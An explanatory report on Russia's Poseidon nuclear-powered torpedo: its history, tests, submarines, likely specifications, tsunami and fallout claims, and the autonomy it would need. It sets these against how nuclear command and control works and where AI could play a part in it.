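# Poseidon, Autonomous Nuclear Delivery Systems and the Risks of AI in Nuclear Command and Control

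## How nuclear forces are commanded and where machines take part

Poseidon is a Russian torpedo with a nuclear reactor, a nuclear warhead and no crew. Russia is still testing it. In late October 2025, President Vladimir Putin claimed that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had then run for a time (Nilsen, 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). Russia's draft armament programme for 2027–2036 names artificial intelligence alongside strategic nuclear forces and uncrewed systems. The priorities that Putin set out on 18 September 2026 include the nuclear triad (missiles on land and in submarines, and bombers), uncrewed systems and digital technologies (Афанасьев, 2026, *Путин провел заседание Военно-промышленной комиссии. Главное*).

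A torpedo that steers itself is very different from a computer that decides to start a nuclear war, but both give a machine some part of the work of nuclear forces. Judging how dangerous that is requires knowing which part, and so some background on how states command these weapons. Most of the public detail concerns the United States. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that nuclear command systems are opaque and differ considerably from state to state. The American system is therefore a fair guide to the steps any nuclear power must go through, but not to how Moscow handles each of them.

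### Deterrence and the second strike

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer unacceptable damage in return. The threat works only if the victim can still retaliate after being hit first. Retaliation with the surviving forces is called a second strike, and states prepare for it mainly by hiding weapons or keeping them on the move. Submarines are the best example because they are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy.

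Hidden weapons are useless if nobody can order their use. An attacker might target a state's leaders, or the links that carry their orders, instead of its submarines. Strategists call this a decapitation strike. A state that wants a dependable second strike therefore has to protect its government and communications network as well as its arsenal.

Nilsen describes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon, for use after the two sides have exchanged warheads.

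Doubts about the second strike can weaken strategic stability even if no one attacks. Su and colleagues define strategic stability as a condition in which states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. They argue that a state that fears for its ability to retaliate, or fears falling behind technologically, may automate its nuclear forces further, diversify them, or plan to fire sooner. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) gives the example of an adversary that could use AI to track submerged submarines reliably. The submarines' owner would lose confidence in its second strike, and both sides would have more reason to shoot first in a crisis.

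### From the sensor to the weapon

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, people, rules and communication links through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that American NC3 consists of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. NC3 is easiest to understand by following how it would handle a single attack.

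Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile within minutes of liftoff. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere then track the missile in mid-flight. These sensors and the staff who interpret their signals make up early warning. The United States uses two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may resemble a rocket on an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo.

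If officers judge the warning credible, they bring the president and senior commanders into a series of secure conferences. Only the president can order a nuclear strike. An aide stays nearby with a briefcase of war plans. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and chooses among prepared options. A command post puts the order into a short, encrypted Emergency Action Message and sends it by several routes at once. Submarines can receive it without surfacing over very low radio frequencies that penetrate seawater.

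The crew compares the message with sealed codes it already holds. Two people must confirm the order and act on it. Most American weapons also carry electronic locks, known as permissive action links, that open only with an authorised code. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows this sequence through an imagined Russian first strike and finds human checks at every critical point. The checks end at launch, after which a bomber crew can still turn back but nobody can disable an intercontinental missile.

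### Launch on warning and its clock

In 1957 the Soviet Union developed the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which could hit the continental United States in under thirty minutes. Nuclear planning still depends on that short flight time. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for a missile fired from a nearby submarine.

A government that detects an attack can use this time to fire its own missiles before the warheads land, which is called launch on warning. It can also wait until the first warheads explode, or ride out the whole attack and retaliate with whatever remains. Hays notes that the United States deliberately leaves its adversaries unsure which it would do.

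Launch on warning appeals to any state with missiles in fixed silos, because an enemy knows where the silos are and could destroy the missiles before they are launched. But detection, assessment, conference, decision, transmission and the crew's own checks must then all fit inside the half hour before impact, and any mistake must be discovered in that time too. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack that did not exist. Under launch on warning, someone has to recognize such an error within minutes. A state that waits until it has been hit before retaliating has the explosions themselves as evidence, which a faulty sensor cannot produce.

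The case for faster machines looks strongest here. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so give leaders more time to confer. But faster assessments could also shorten deliberation if they lead commanders to expect quick decisions. The outcome depends more on procedure than on software. Shanahan points out that in other nuclear situations, leaders may have days or weeks to decide.

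### Always and never

Two requirements shape the whole chain. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* states that a nuclear weapon "must always detonate on an intended target when authorized by the President". It must never detonate in any other circumstances. Specialists call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

Most measures that help prevent an unauthorised launch also make a valid order somewhat less likely to be carried out, and the reverse is also true. If a navy adds a second lock to each missile, an unauthorised launch becomes less likely, but a valid order has one more way to fail. If it adds a spare transmitter, a valid order is more likely to get through, but one more device could send a false order.

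The United States quantifies part of the "always" half. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a reading of an American testing instruction, describes a measure of the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything needed to commit the weapon. The military's tests of this run from the sending of the message to the weapon's release. But the military does not combine the result with its figures for the reliability of the weapons, so the overall probability remains unknown. The "never" half is harder to measure, because decades without an accidental detonation do not show how close anyone came to one.

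A machine that relays orders when people cannot makes retaliation more certain, but it also removes a person who might have noticed that an order was wrong.

### Autonomy, and what kind of software

Autonomy here means a machine's ability to choose and carry out steps without instructions from a person at that moment. People usually describe degrees of autonomy by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take a given step until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time.

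Governments freely use phrases such as "human in the loop", but Su and colleagues find no shared definition of them. The phrases cause confusion partly because each describes a single step. A missile crew is in the loop at launch and out of it a second later. Describing a whole nuclear force as "human in the loop" is therefore not very informative unless the reader knows which steps need human approval.

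A supervisor on the loop also needs enough time to notice a problem and a working link to the machine.

The word "AI" covers programs that work and fail in different ways. In a rule-based program, engineers write the rules by hand. For example, a rule might raise an alarm if a heat source is bright enough and climbs fast enough. Engineers can read the rule afterwards and trace why the alarm went off. In machine learning, developers supply many examples, and a procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the examples. The resulting program may contain no rule that a person could read. A language model is a machine-learning system trained on text. It can answer questions, make plans and act through other software.

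Nuclear warning systems have long relied on rules written by people. The American air-defence network SAGE, begun in the early 1950s, used large computers to process radar data. Later radars filtered out clutter automatically, and by the 1970s satellites could automatically distinguish a missile's exhaust plume from its background. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains that early-warning systems use rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators to validate. Planners have preferred programs whose reasoning is predictable and can be checked.

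Mishra and Reiner write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. In the same month, Shanahan, a retired American general, wrote that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Both can be right if Mishra and Reiner are counting the old rule-based programs and Shanahan means newer machine-learning systems. However, this distinction does not fully separate the two accounts, because Mishra and Reiner also describe machine-learning tools that feed data to American warning centres.

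A learned program fails in cases its data did not cover, just as a written rule fails in cases its author did not foresee, but the people relying on a learned program may have no way to tell why it failed. Su and colleagues add that there have been very few nuclear crises from which a program could learn.

### Judging, ordering, steering

A machine can act at three places in the chain. It can judge whether an attack is under way, pass on the order to fire, and steer the weapon to its target. A state can automate any one of these jobs and leave the others to people.

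Machines can help judge whether an attack is under way. A warning satellite's software may pick out a missile plume before any analyst has looked at the data. If the president then orders a reply by bomber, people pass on the order and fly the weapon to its target.

An American example of a machine used for ordering is the Emergency Rocket Communications System, from 1961. If leaders could no longer transmit orders themselves, a rocket would broadcast the launch codes in flight. The system only relayed the codes and had no part in deciding whether an attack was real. The codes went to operating centres, where crews still had to act on them.

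Steering is the most familiar job machines do in a nuclear strike. People assess the attack, the president orders a launch, and a crew fires an intercontinental missile, which then guides itself.

A nuclear weapon with nobody aboard is nothing new, but Poseidon differs in how long it could take to reach its target. The newspaper El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* gives it a range of up to 10,000 kilometres and a speed of up to 100 knots, or about 185 kilometres an hour. At that speed the full distance takes 54 hours. Il Giornale's *Khabarovsk, il sottomarino russo che può lanciare i Poseidon* gives lower figures of 70 knots and a little over 8,000 kilometres, or roughly 62 hours of travel. It also relays a caution from the analyst H.I. Sutton that much of what circulates about the weapon is exaggerated or speculative. Still, at any speed in this range,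 a full-distance voyage would take two days or more, and a slower approach would take longer.

That slowness matters little for a second-strike weapon, since a port cannot move. It also means that the half-hour deadline that leads states to automate warning gives Russia no reason to automate the decision to fire Poseidon.

The long voyage does change the steering. A ballistic missile's engines burn for a few minutes and then its warhead mostly coasts, so its computer has little left to do, whereas Poseidon has to navigate for days. During that time, the two governments might agree to a ceasefire, or the warning that prompted the launch might turn out to be false. Bombers are slow too, but they carry a crew that can receive new orders and turn around. Poseidon would give Russia's leaders far longer to change their minds than a missile does, but they could use that time only if a message could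 reach the torpedo and its computer would act on it.

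## The Poseidon torpedo: design, tests and what it could do

### From the T-15 to Status-6

The Soviet Union first tried to build a giant nuclear torpedo in the early 1950s, before it had any missile that could reach the United States. The T-15, meant to destroy naval bases and ports, was nearly 24 metres long and weighed about 40 tonnes. Engineers laid out the first Soviet nuclear submarine around a single tube for it. But the torpedo ran on batteries and could travel only about 30 kilometres, so the submarine would have had to come that close to a defended harbour before firing. Secrecy kept the navy out of the project until 1954. When naval officers saw the plans, they objected that a submarine was unlikely to get near enough, and the designers replaced the T-15 with ordinary torpedoes.

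A nuclear engine would solve the range problem, and in 1961 the physicist Andrei Sakharov thought of using one. He had just helped build the largest bomb ever exploded, with a yield of about 50 megatons (the energy of 50 million tonnes of TNT), and he worried that air defences would shoot down any bomber carrying it. In his memoirs he describes a nuclear-powered torpedo with a 100-megaton warhead, which a submarine could fire at a port from several hundred kilometres away. He took the idea to Rear Admiral Pyotr Fomin, who was disgusted by the prospect of killing so many people. Sakharov felt ashamed and dropped the idea.

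Popular histories often give the T-15 a 100-megaton warhead as well. That is very unlikely, because the most powerful Soviet bomb of 1953 yielded only about 0.4 megatons. The same figure still appears in descriptions of Poseidon.

Accounts differ on when work on Poseidon itself began. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026) dates the project to the 1980s. In 2015 the Washington Free Beacon, an American news site, reported from Pentagon sources that Russia was developing a secret underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, as Portal Obronny's *2M39 Posejdon* recounts. That November, Russian television footage of a meeting between Putin and defence-industry leaders showed a page about a system called "Status-6". TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025) notes that the page showed it as an autonomous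 underwater vehicle. The page said the system was meant to damage an enemy's coastal economy and create wide zones of radioactive contamination that nobody could use for a long time. It is unclear whether officials meant viewers to see the page.

Putin presented the weapon publicly on 1 March 2018. According to Kommersant, he promised a vehicle that would cross oceans quickly and quietly at great depth, carrying either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Its targets would be aircraft carrier groups, coastal fortifications and infrastructure. The list does not include contaminating a coastline, which was the stated purpose in 2015.

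### What Russia has tested

The Pentagon reportedly detected a first launch in November 2016, from the test submarine Sarov. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of underwater trials to December 2018. It also lists an apparently aborted test in November 2022, a launch of a mock-up from the submarine Belgorod in January 2023, and a possible further test that June. The January launch was a "throw test", which TWZ says probably means that the submarine ejected a dummy without a running reactor and a support ship then collected it.

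The most important test so far took place, if Putin's account is right, on 28 October 2025. He announced it the next day while visiting wounded soldiers at a Moscow hospital, as recorded in TASS's *Poseidon, media access to trapped Kiev forces, soldiers’ heroism*. He said that, for the first time, the reactor had started and powered the torpedo "for a certain period of time", in Nilsen's translation, after a submarine launched it with its booster engine. The reported remarks about the test give no distance, duration, speed or depth, so they are compatible with either a voyage of several hundred kilometres or a reactor that ran for a few minutes.

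TWZ found no independent verification. It saw few obvious signs of the Russian support ship and NATO intelligence vessel movements it would have expected. However, a ship-tracking analyst spotted six unidentified ships that day off the eastern coast of Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago where Russia has often tested weapons.

In January 2023 the state news agency TASS reported that the torpedo's power plant had passed its trials and that the first batch of weapons was ready. If, as Putin claimed, October 2025 was the first time the reactor ran after a submarine launch, the factory had finished that batch almost three years before anyone had shown that the weapon's main feature worked at sea.

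The Insider argues that Russia can never test Poseidon as a complete system, because the environmental damage would be too great. That is true of the warhead, but every country tests its nuclear missiles without live warheads. The reactor is a better reason for doubt, because it has to work for days without maintenance and Russia has published nothing that shows it can.

### The submarines and the date of deployment

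Russia's navy has one submarine that can carry Poseidon, the Belgorod. It began as a cruise-missile submarine of the Soviet Oscar II design, and shipbuilders rebuilt it into the longest submarine in the world. It joined the navy in July 2022. According to most reports, it can carry six Poseidons, though The Insider reports four launch tubes.

Khabarovsk is the first submarine designed for the weapon from the start. The Sevmash shipyard began building it in 2014 and launched it on 1 November 2025, five years after it was supposed to enter service. Nilsen found reports on Russian military blogs that it first put to sea on 17 August 2026, but no announcement from the shipyard. The submarine resembles a shortened ballistic-missile submarine and reportedly holds six Poseidons. Kristensen and colleagues expect both boats to operate from Kamchatka, on the Pacific. Nilsen reports that Russia is building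 a dedicated facility for the torpedo there.

Russian sources disagree about when Khabarovsk will enter service. The weekly newspaper Argumenty i Fakty gives the end of 2026. On 30 October 2026, Sputnik quoted Vladimir Maltsev, the head of a Russian fleet-support organisation, as saying it would be soon. A day earlier, Lenta.ru summarised an article in the newspaper Izvestia that estimated a year or two. The longer estimate is more believable. Kristensen and colleagues note that Russia's newest ballistic-missile submarine took about a year to get from its first sea trials to the fleet, and Khabarovsk would have to do it in four months to meet the earliest date.

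A third submarine, Orenburg, is under construction. Some reports add a fourth, Ulyanovsk, but Nilsen writes that it is not known whether work on another boat has begun. In January 2019 the Russian press, citing an unnamed defence-industry source, reported a plan for more than 30 Poseidons on four submarines, two in the Northern Fleet and two in the Pacific. At six per submarine, four boats would carry only 24, so the plan would have required either larger submarines or a reserve on shore.

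The torpedo is further from deployment than the submarines. In July 2026 Putin said that Russia was moving towards finishing Poseidon and putting it on combat duty, RIA Novosti reported. Kristensen and colleagues did not believe it was operational as of March 2026, and gave 2027 as the scheduled delivery date. In October the military expert Dmitry Kornev told Izvestia that the torpedo still had to undergo comprehensive trials aboard Belgorod before the navy could deploy it. Experts the newspaper consulted expected the first duty patrols by the end of the 2020s, according to Lenta.ru. Russia has many times announced progress on Poseidon and then missed the date, so even that forecast may be optimistic.

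### Size, reactor and warhead

Few firm facts about the design are public. The table separates claims by the Russian state or its news agency, estimates by outsiders, and speculation.

| Feature | Reported value | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 20 m | TWZ, from Russian media | Outside estimate |
| Length | 24 m | Nilsen | Outside estimate |
| Diameter | About 1.8 m | TWZ, from Russian media | Outside estimate |
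| Weight | About 100 tonnes | TWZ and Portal Obronny | Outside estimate |
| Reactor | Cooled by liquid metal | TWZ, from arms control experts | Outside estimate |
| Top speed | 100 knots | El Cronista, from Russian Defence Ministry material | Official claim |
| Top speed | 60–70 knots | TASS, as cited by Portal Obronny | Official claim |
| Depth | About 1,000 m | El Cronista, from Russian Defence Ministry material | Official claim |
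| Depth | Up to 900 m | il Giornale | Outside estimate |
| Range | 10,000 km | El Cronista, from Russian Defence Ministry material | Official claim |
| Range | Over 8,000 km | il Giornale | Outside estimate |
| Warhead | More powerful than the Sarmat missile | Putin | Official claim |
| Warhead | 2 megatons | TWZ, from arms control experts | Outside estimate |
| Warhead | 10 or 100 megatons | il Giornale, from unnamed sources | Speculation |
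| Warhead casing | Material added to increase fallout | TWZ, from unconfirmed reports | Speculation |

The two official speeds are far apart, and Kommersant gives an even higher one, 200 kilometres an hour (108 knots). According to TWZ, 100 knots may well be an exaggeration. There is some physical reason to agree, because the power needed to push a body through water grows roughly with the cube of its speed. Going from 70 knots to 100 would take almost three times as much power from a reactor that has to fit inside a hull less than two metres wide.

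The range figures matter less than they seem to because a reactor can run for a very long time without refuelling. In practice, the torpedo's range is limited by how long its machinery keeps working and how well it can navigate.

Two megatons is the most plausible yield on present evidence, though it is hard to reconcile with Putin's comparison. TASS's *Poseidon underwater vehicle’s capacity exceeds that of Sarmat missile* quotes him as saying that Poseidon's "capacity significantly exceeds that of Sarmat", Russia's newest heavy missile. Analysts expect Sarmat to carry about ten warheads of several hundred kilotons each. A two-megaton Poseidon would be more powerful than any one of those warheads but less powerful than all of them combined. There is even less evidence for the 100-megaton figure. The bomb that Sakharov's team exploded in 1961 was about 2.1 metres across and would not fit inside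 a 1.8-metre hull. A modern design might be slimmer, but there is no evidence that Russia has built one.

### Why a fast torpedo is a loud one

At 70 knots, about 130 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would take 77 hours to travel its full range of 10,000 kilometres. At 30 knots it would take 180 hours, or seven and a half days. San Francisco is closer, about 6,000 kilometres from the Kamchatka base in a direct line, which Poseidon would cover in 46 hours at 70 knots or four and a half days at 30 knots.

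Poseidon is much harder to hear at 30 knots than at 70. The higher speed takes nearly 13 times as much power, so the pumps and turbines make more noise, and the water flowing past the hull becomes turbulent and loud. A fast propeller also causes cavitation, in which the pressure around the blades drops so far that the water there turns to vapour. The bubbles then collapse with a sharp crackle that sonar operators can recognise.

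Depth reduces the torpedo's noise because the pressure at 1,000 metres, about a hundred times that at the surface, keeps bubbles from forming. But it does not quiet the machinery. In much of the world's ocean, 1,000 metres is also close to the layer of water that carries sound farthest, so a noisy torpedo at that depth might be audible from very far away.

Estimates attributed to Russian designers suggest that Poseidon could become much easier to detect as it speeds up. By these estimates, a modern American submarine would detect it from about 3 kilometres away if it travelled at 30 knots, 29 kilometres at 40 knots and 43 kilometres at 50 knots. The designers had an interest in making it look hard to detect at low speed, and real detection ranges vary greatly with the temperature and depth of the water. Still, physics would lead one to expect the detection range to increase with speed.

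Poseidon could therefore cross the ocean slowly and accelerate only at the end. Covering the last 100 kilometres at 70 knots instead of 30 would shorten a week-long voyage by only about an hour, but it would leave defenders less time to shoot.

### Could a navy find it and stop it?

The military expert Dmitry Boltenkov told Izvestia, according to Lenta.ru, that Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean and "come to life" on a signal. He thinks a navy could find it only by chance when it is moving slowly at its working depth, and that only a few types of torpedo could catch it, with a lot of luck. Putin has said that nobody can intercept it.

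Boltenkov's point about the open ocean is reasonable. If a patrol can hear a slow torpedo only from a few kilometres away, it has almost no chance of finding one in the Pacific. Chasing a Poseidon travelling at 70 knots is no easier, because a slower torpedo would never catch up. An 80-knot torpedo fired from 5 kilometres behind would close the gap at only 10 knots, so it would need about 16 minutes and have to run 40 kilometres to reach its target.

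Covert Shores' *Countering Russian Poseidon Torpedo* concludes that defences would have to be positioned ahead of the weapon. It proposes laying lines of underwater microphones across the likely route, with mines that release torpedoes, so that an attack can quickly follow detection. No such network is known to exist, and it would be expensive, but a defender may be able to guard the approaches to its most important ports even if it cannot search an ocean.

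Geography helps the defender. Most large harbours lie behind a continental shelf, a broad ledge usually less than 200 metres below the surface. Once Poseidon crosses onto the shelf, it can no longer dive to 1,000 metres and must pass through water that the defender knows well. If it speeds up there, it becomes easier to hear. However, shallow water is noisy and sound echoes off the seabed, so sonar works less well than in the open sea.

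The submarines may also be a weak point, because there are very few of them and all are large. But their torpedoes can travel 10,000 kilometres, so they do not need to come near the enemy. They can fire from waters that the Russian fleet protects, which was not possible with the T-15.

Some analysts expect Poseidon to be very effective against aircraft carriers, according to il Giornale. But a carrier can move hundreds of kilometres in a day, so a torpedo that takes days to arrive would need either updates on the ship's position along the way or sensors good enough to find it without them.

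### The radioactive tsunami

Russian commentators have claimed that Poseidon could raise enormous waves. The television presenter Dmitry Kiselyov said that one exploding off Britain could cause a tsunami that would destroy the island, according to The Insider. Portal Obronny relays a claim that a single two-megaton warhead could raise a wave up to 500 metres high. Maltsev told his audience in October 2026 that the "shock wave" could reach 200 metres, which makes sense only if he meant the height of a water wave, since a megaton blast reaches much farther.

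An underwater nuclear explosion makes waves by turning the surrounding water into a huge bubble of hot gas and steam, which pushes the sea upwards and outwards and bursts through the surface. Water then rushes back into the hole and overshoots, and waves spread out in rings, as they do from a stone dropped in a pond. Only a few per cent of the bomb's energy goes into these waves, while most of it goes into heat and the shock through the water.

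An earthquake, by contrast, can lift or drop hundreds of kilometres of seabed at once and move the whole depth of the ocean above it. The resulting waves are so long that they lose little energy crossing an ocean, and water may keep pouring inland for ten minutes or more. Waves from a megaton explosion are only a few kilometres long. They spread in every direction and separate into a train of smaller waves as they travel, and each pushes at the shore for less than a minute.

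The United States measured such waves in the Baker test of July 1946, when it exploded a nuclear bomb of a little over 20 kilotons underwater in the lagoon at Bikini Atoll. The waves were about 29 metres high 300 metres from the explosion, but under 3 metres high less than 4 kilometres away. Their height was roughly inversely proportional to distance from the explosion.

The American government's handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977) gives an approximate rule for explosions in deep water. In metric units it is

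H ≈ 3,760 × W^0.54 / R

where H is the height of the wave from trough to crest in metres, W the yield in kilotons and R the distance in metres. For two megatons, this gives about 23 metres at a distance of 10 kilometres, 4.6 metres at 50 kilometres and 2.3 metres at 100 kilometres. A height of 500 metres would occur only within half a kilometre of the explosion, inside the hole that the bomb had just made in the sea, where the rule no longer applies.

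The rule also assumes water at least 500 metres deep. In shallower water the explosion has less water to push aside, so the waves are smaller. An attacker therefore has to choose between exploding Poseidon far out, where it makes its largest waves, and bringing it close to the city. Off New York, water that deep starts more than 150 kilometres from the harbour. A wave from a two-megaton bomb would shrink to about 1.5 metres over that distance. Off San Francisco the deep water is only some 50 kilometres away, but a winter storm can raise higher waves than the bomb would send.

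A 1968 study by William Van Dorn and colleagues for the US Office of Naval Research found that large waves from explosions would break on the continental shelf and lose most of their energy there. A wave breaks when its height approaches the depth of the water beneath it, so a 500-metre wave could not cross a shelf 200 metres deep.

A two-megaton bomb releases about 8 × 10^15 joules, more than the roughly 3 × 10^15 joules that scientists have estimated for the 2011 Japanese tsunami, but very little of the bomb's energy would reach the coast. If 5 per cent goes into waves and they spread evenly, a 10-kilometre stretch of shore 50 kilometres away would receive about 3 per cent of the wave energy. That is less than a fifth of one per cent of the bomb's energy, or about 3 kilotons, before any losses from waves breaking on the continental shelf. One popular rebuttal of the tsunami story, that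 the 2011 earthquake was more than 160,000 times as energetic as the 1961 bomb, is misleading because that figure describes the movement of the whole fault, and very little of that energy went into the sea.

The Insider is therefore right that Poseidon could not cause a catastrophic tsunami, at least with the yield that most experts assume. A 100-megaton warhead would make waves about eight times as high and could seriously flood a coast with deep water nearby.

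### What it would do to a port

The most destructive way to use Poseidon against a city would also be the simplest: exploding it in the harbour. Most harbours are less than 20 metres deep, so a two-megaton explosion there would act much like one at ground level. It would wreck the port and most of the city for several kilometres around. It would also throw up a huge amount of water and mud mixed with radioactive material, which would fall downwind. The American Bravo test of 1954, a 15-megaton explosion on a coral reef, spread dangerous fallout over about 18,000 square kilometres. Fallout from Poseidon would cover a smaller area if its warhead is as small as experts think, but that area would be populated.

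If the warhead exploded deeper or farther out, more of the radioactivity would stay in the sea, where currents would dilute it. Some would still reach the shore in mist. In the Baker test, a ring of radioactive spray rolled outwards from the base of the water column and soaked the empty ships anchored nearby. Sailors mostly failed to scrub and hose them clean, and the navy eventually sank many of the ships.

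A contaminated port would pose the same problem on a larger scale, with cranes, quays, warehouses and mud in place of ships. As a rule of thumb, fallout becomes ten times weaker each time its age increases sevenfold, so its radiation falls to about a hundredth of its one-hour level after two days and about a thousandth after two weeks. Rescuers might be able to work there briefly within days. But caesium-137, which takes 30 years to lose half its strength, clings to mud and concrete. Reopening the port would mean dredging the harbour and removing or replacing much of what stood around it, and a country that had just been through a nuclear war might have nobody to do that.

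The 2015 page about long-lasting contamination led some commentators to suggest that Poseidon would carry a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon wrapped in ordinary cobalt. The cobalt absorbs neutrons from the explosion and becomes cobalt-60, which gives off penetrating gamma rays and loses half its radioactivity in a little over five years. The physicist Leo Szilard described the idea in 1950 as a warning that people could build weapons able to end human life.

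No Russian official is known to have confirmed a cobalt warhead, and it would be an odd choice for most military purposes. According to Carey Sublette, who compiles the online Nuclear Weapon Archive, the fallout from an ordinary thermonuclear bomb is about 15,000 times as intense as that from a cobalt bomb of similar size after one hour, and five times as intense after a month. The two are roughly equal after half a year. Cobalt fallout is then more intense, by a factor of about eight after one year and 150 after five. Cobalt would thus add few deaths in the first weeks. It would mainly keep survivors from returning, and in an underwater explosion much of it would end up in the sea.

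Using cobalt would fit the purpose described on the 2015 page, so the idea is not absurd. But an ordinary two-megaton warhead detonated in a harbour would leave the port unusable for a long time, so Russia could achieve that purpose without cobalt.

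## What Poseidon must do on its own after launch

Popular descriptions of Poseidon often say, usually without a source, that AI guides it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) found that the Russian government had said little about this, and cited only a 2016 Russian article suggesting that the torpedo might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces. In 2019, an unnamed defence-industry source told TASS that a "fully automated operation system" would get the torpedo past any barrier (*Poseidon to be able to autonomously avoid any enemy defense systems*). TASS had no official confirmation, and a fully automated system can run entirely on hand-written rules.

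The nearest thing to an official statement on Poseidon's autonomy is a July 2018 announcement by the Russian Defence Ministry. According to World Defence Forum's *Russia to Deploy Over 30 Nuclear-Capable ‘Poseidon’ Underwater Drones* (2019), the ministry said that sea trials were focused on guidance and autonomous underwater travel. Any torpedo meant to cross an ocean would need such trials, whether or not it used machine learning.

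Russia has researchers in this field. A 2014 project summary describes state-funded work on control systems for underwater transport vehicles "with elements of artificial intelligence". The project's planned budget was about 13 million roubles, then a little over 300,000 dollars. In *The method of intelligent mission planning for autonomous underwater vehicles*, Gribova, Shalfeeva and colleagues (2025) still describe correcting a mission automatically in real time as the key problem. Their paper covers research and technical tasks, so it is evidence of Russian expertise but not of what is inside the torpedo.

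The voyage itself is a better guide to what Poseidon needs, and most of it could run on fixed rules.

### Launch and reactor start

Putin said that in the October 2025 test, a booster motor pushed the torpedo away from the submarine before the reactor started. That order makes sense because a reactor running inside the launch tube could irradiate the crew and would have little water to carry away its heat. *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems* (Hruby, 2019) recounts Putin's 2018 claim that the reactor reaches full power 200 times faster than a submarine's.

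Fixed rules would be enough to run the reactor. The computer follows a start-up sequence, measures temperature and power, and adjusts the reactor to keep both within limits. Machine learning might detect a failing pump early, but nobody is aboard to repair it. There is no public evidence that Russia uses machine learning to manage the reactor.

It is hard to decide what rules Poseidon should follow when its reactor develops a fault. A power station's safety system shuts the reactor down if a reading goes too far out of range. The same rule in Poseidon would leave a nuclear warhead adrift in the ocean, so its designers may prefer to let a damaged reactor keep running.

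### Finding its position

Satellite navigation signals fade within centimetres of entering seawater. Poseidon could raise an antenna above the surface, but it would have to leave the depths that protect it, and the satellites might not survive a nuclear war. Covert Shores suggests that Russia may have wanted the weapon partly because it could navigate without satellites.

The obvious substitute is inertial navigation. Accelerometers measure each change in speed, gyroscopes measure each turn, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point. Small measurement errors also accumulate. An airliner's system typically drifts by about one nautical mile (1.9 kilometres) an hour. At that rate, Poseidon would be roughly 85 kilometres off course after the 46-hour run from Kamchatka to San Francisco. Submarines carry much better instruments. With a drift of one nautical mile a day, the error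 would be about 3.5 kilometres after the 46-hour run and 8 kilometres after a slower one of four and a half days.

A two-megaton warhead might still destroy a city despite an error of that size, but the entrance to San Francisco Bay is only about 1.6 kilometres wide. The torpedo would have to correct its position on the way to get into the harbour.

Poseidon could find its position by matching the seabed to a chart. A downward-pointing sonar would repeatedly measure the depth of the seabed along the route, and a computer would find where those depths most closely match a stored chart. American cruise missiles have used the same method over land since the 1980s, with radar in place of sonar. The method fails over flat seabed, and ships have mapped only a little over a quarter of the world's ocean floor in detail. But Russia would need good charts of only a few stretches along each route, and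 it has survey ships that could make them in peacetime.

Another kind of sonar measures speed from the change in pitch of an echo off the seabed, which slows the build-up of error in inertial navigation. It usually has to be within several hundred metres of the seabed, so it would be out of range over most of the deep ocean.

All of these methods work with ordinary equations. Machine learning could help match a poor sonar profile to a poor chart, but there is no public evidence that Russia has tried this in Poseidon.

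### Obstacles and pursuers

At a depth of 1,000 metres, Poseidon has little to hit except underwater mountains, some of which are missing from charts. In January 2005 the American submarine San Francisco ran into one near Guam, and a sailor died. A forward-pointing sonar with a simple rule, such as climbing if something lies ahead, would avoid most of them. But at 70 knots Poseidon covers 36 metres every second, and its own noise would drown out faint echoes. Going slower would make the mountains easier to avoid and the torpedo quieter.

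The strongest argument for using machine learning in Poseidon is that it could help the torpedo evade pursuers. A fixed rule might turn the torpedo away from any sonar pulse above a certain loudness, but an enemy who worked out the rule could use loud pulses to drive it towards a minefield. A program trained by machine learning might be able to distinguish a fishing boat from a frigate, or a distant sonar search from an approaching torpedo, and respond differently to each. To train it, though, Russia would need recordings of Western forces attacking something like Poseidon, and very few of those can exist. Developers could use simulations instead, but the program's performance would depend on how well they had guessed Western tactics.

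Covert Shores expects the routes and operating modes to be simple and fairly direct, for the sake of reliability. This is more convincing than the claims of TASS's unnamed source, because speed and depth already give the torpedo much of its protection, and every detour would add to the time its machinery has to keep working.

### Target and detonation

A port does not move, so fixed rules are enough to recognise it. Poseidon needs to do little more than reach the right coordinates and check the shape of the seabed.

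A moving aircraft carrier is a much harder target because Poseidon would have to tell it apart from other ships, a task that suits machine learning. Hruby mentions reports of a sonar in the nose for attacking carrier groups, but a sonar could supply data to a program with or without machine learning. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon could select its own targets. They warn that a nuclear weapon with that ability could widen a war by hitting the wrong target, perhaps in an uninvolved country.

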